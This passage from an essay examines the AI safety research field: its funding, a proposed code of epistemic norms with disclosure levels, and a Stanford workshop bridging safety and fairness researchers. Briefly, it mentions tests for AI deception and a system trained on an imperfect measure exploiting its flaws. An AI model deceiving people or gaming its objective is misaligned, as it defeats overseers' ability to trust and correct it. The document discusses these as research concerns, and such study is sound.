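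Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the community that Transformer criticises. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer would therefore have more reason to understate the field's faults than to exaggerate them.

Moving closer to mainstream computer science would bring its own problems. The paper by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the issue's introduction argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. If that is right, AI safety researchers who gave up their forums for the big conferences might exchange one set of unexamined assumptions for another.

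A different answer is to keep the community but make its claims easier for outsiders to check. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a record of what remains uncertain. Reviewers, funders or laboratories would score research against it. Some results are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full, so the code has four levels of disclosure. A good score would certify only that other people could examine the evidence, not that an AI system is safe.

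Navaie tried some of the underlying measures on ten alignment papers. Nine discussed the limits of their results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to disprove its main claim. Independent checking therefore appears to be uncommon, although with only ten papers the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and Navaie alone scored them.

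The code addresses groupthink about results better than groupthink about research priorities. An outside team could confirm that a test for deception works as described without asking whether deception was the right thing to study. Someone also has to pay for the checking, and a laboratory that adopts the rules before its rivals will publish more slowly than they do. Navaie accepts that this is a coordination problem and looks to institutions to solve it.

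### A meeting across the divide

An autumn workshop at Stanford tried to bring the two sides together in person by inviting AI safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. Its subject was "sociotechnical AI safety", which means studying AI systems along with the people and institutions around them. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports in *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* that it organised the workshop with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and a laboratory at the Australian National University.

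In the opening talk, Ahmed argued that shared ideology had made the AI safety community's field-building enviably effective. Several later speakers applied one side's methods to the other side's problems. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT argued that more people should take part in developing AI, drawing on the standard safety argument that a system trained to maximise an imperfect measure will exploit the measure's flaws. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented an experiment in which members of the public helped to write the rules for training a language model. That model did modestly better on some tests of bias than one trained on rules written by researchers. Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila institute in Montreal recommended a method from safety engineering that starts by listing possible harms and works back to their causes.

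These talks were closer to "critical bridging", Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's term for engaging directly with disagreements, than to two groups merely meeting in the same place. But the speakers mostly presented work they had already done, so the talks are not evidence that the meeting created new collaborations.

The centre mentions no joint paper or project from the workshop. It says that Seth Lazar, one of the organisers, and other participants were planning a series of related events. Rismani later co-wrote *Studying People to Study AI*, which surveyed researchers from both fields, but the centre names none of her five co-authors as a participant, and there is no sign that the workshop led to the study.

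The lack of a known joint paper is weak evidence that the workshop failed. The centre names 14 participants, who form 91 possible pairs. If attending raised each pair's chance of working together by 0.12 percentage points, as sharing a room did at Harvard Medical School, the expected gain would be about 0.1 collaborations. The organisers could learn more by checking whether attendees, including those who did not speak, wrote with or cited people from the other field more often afterwards.
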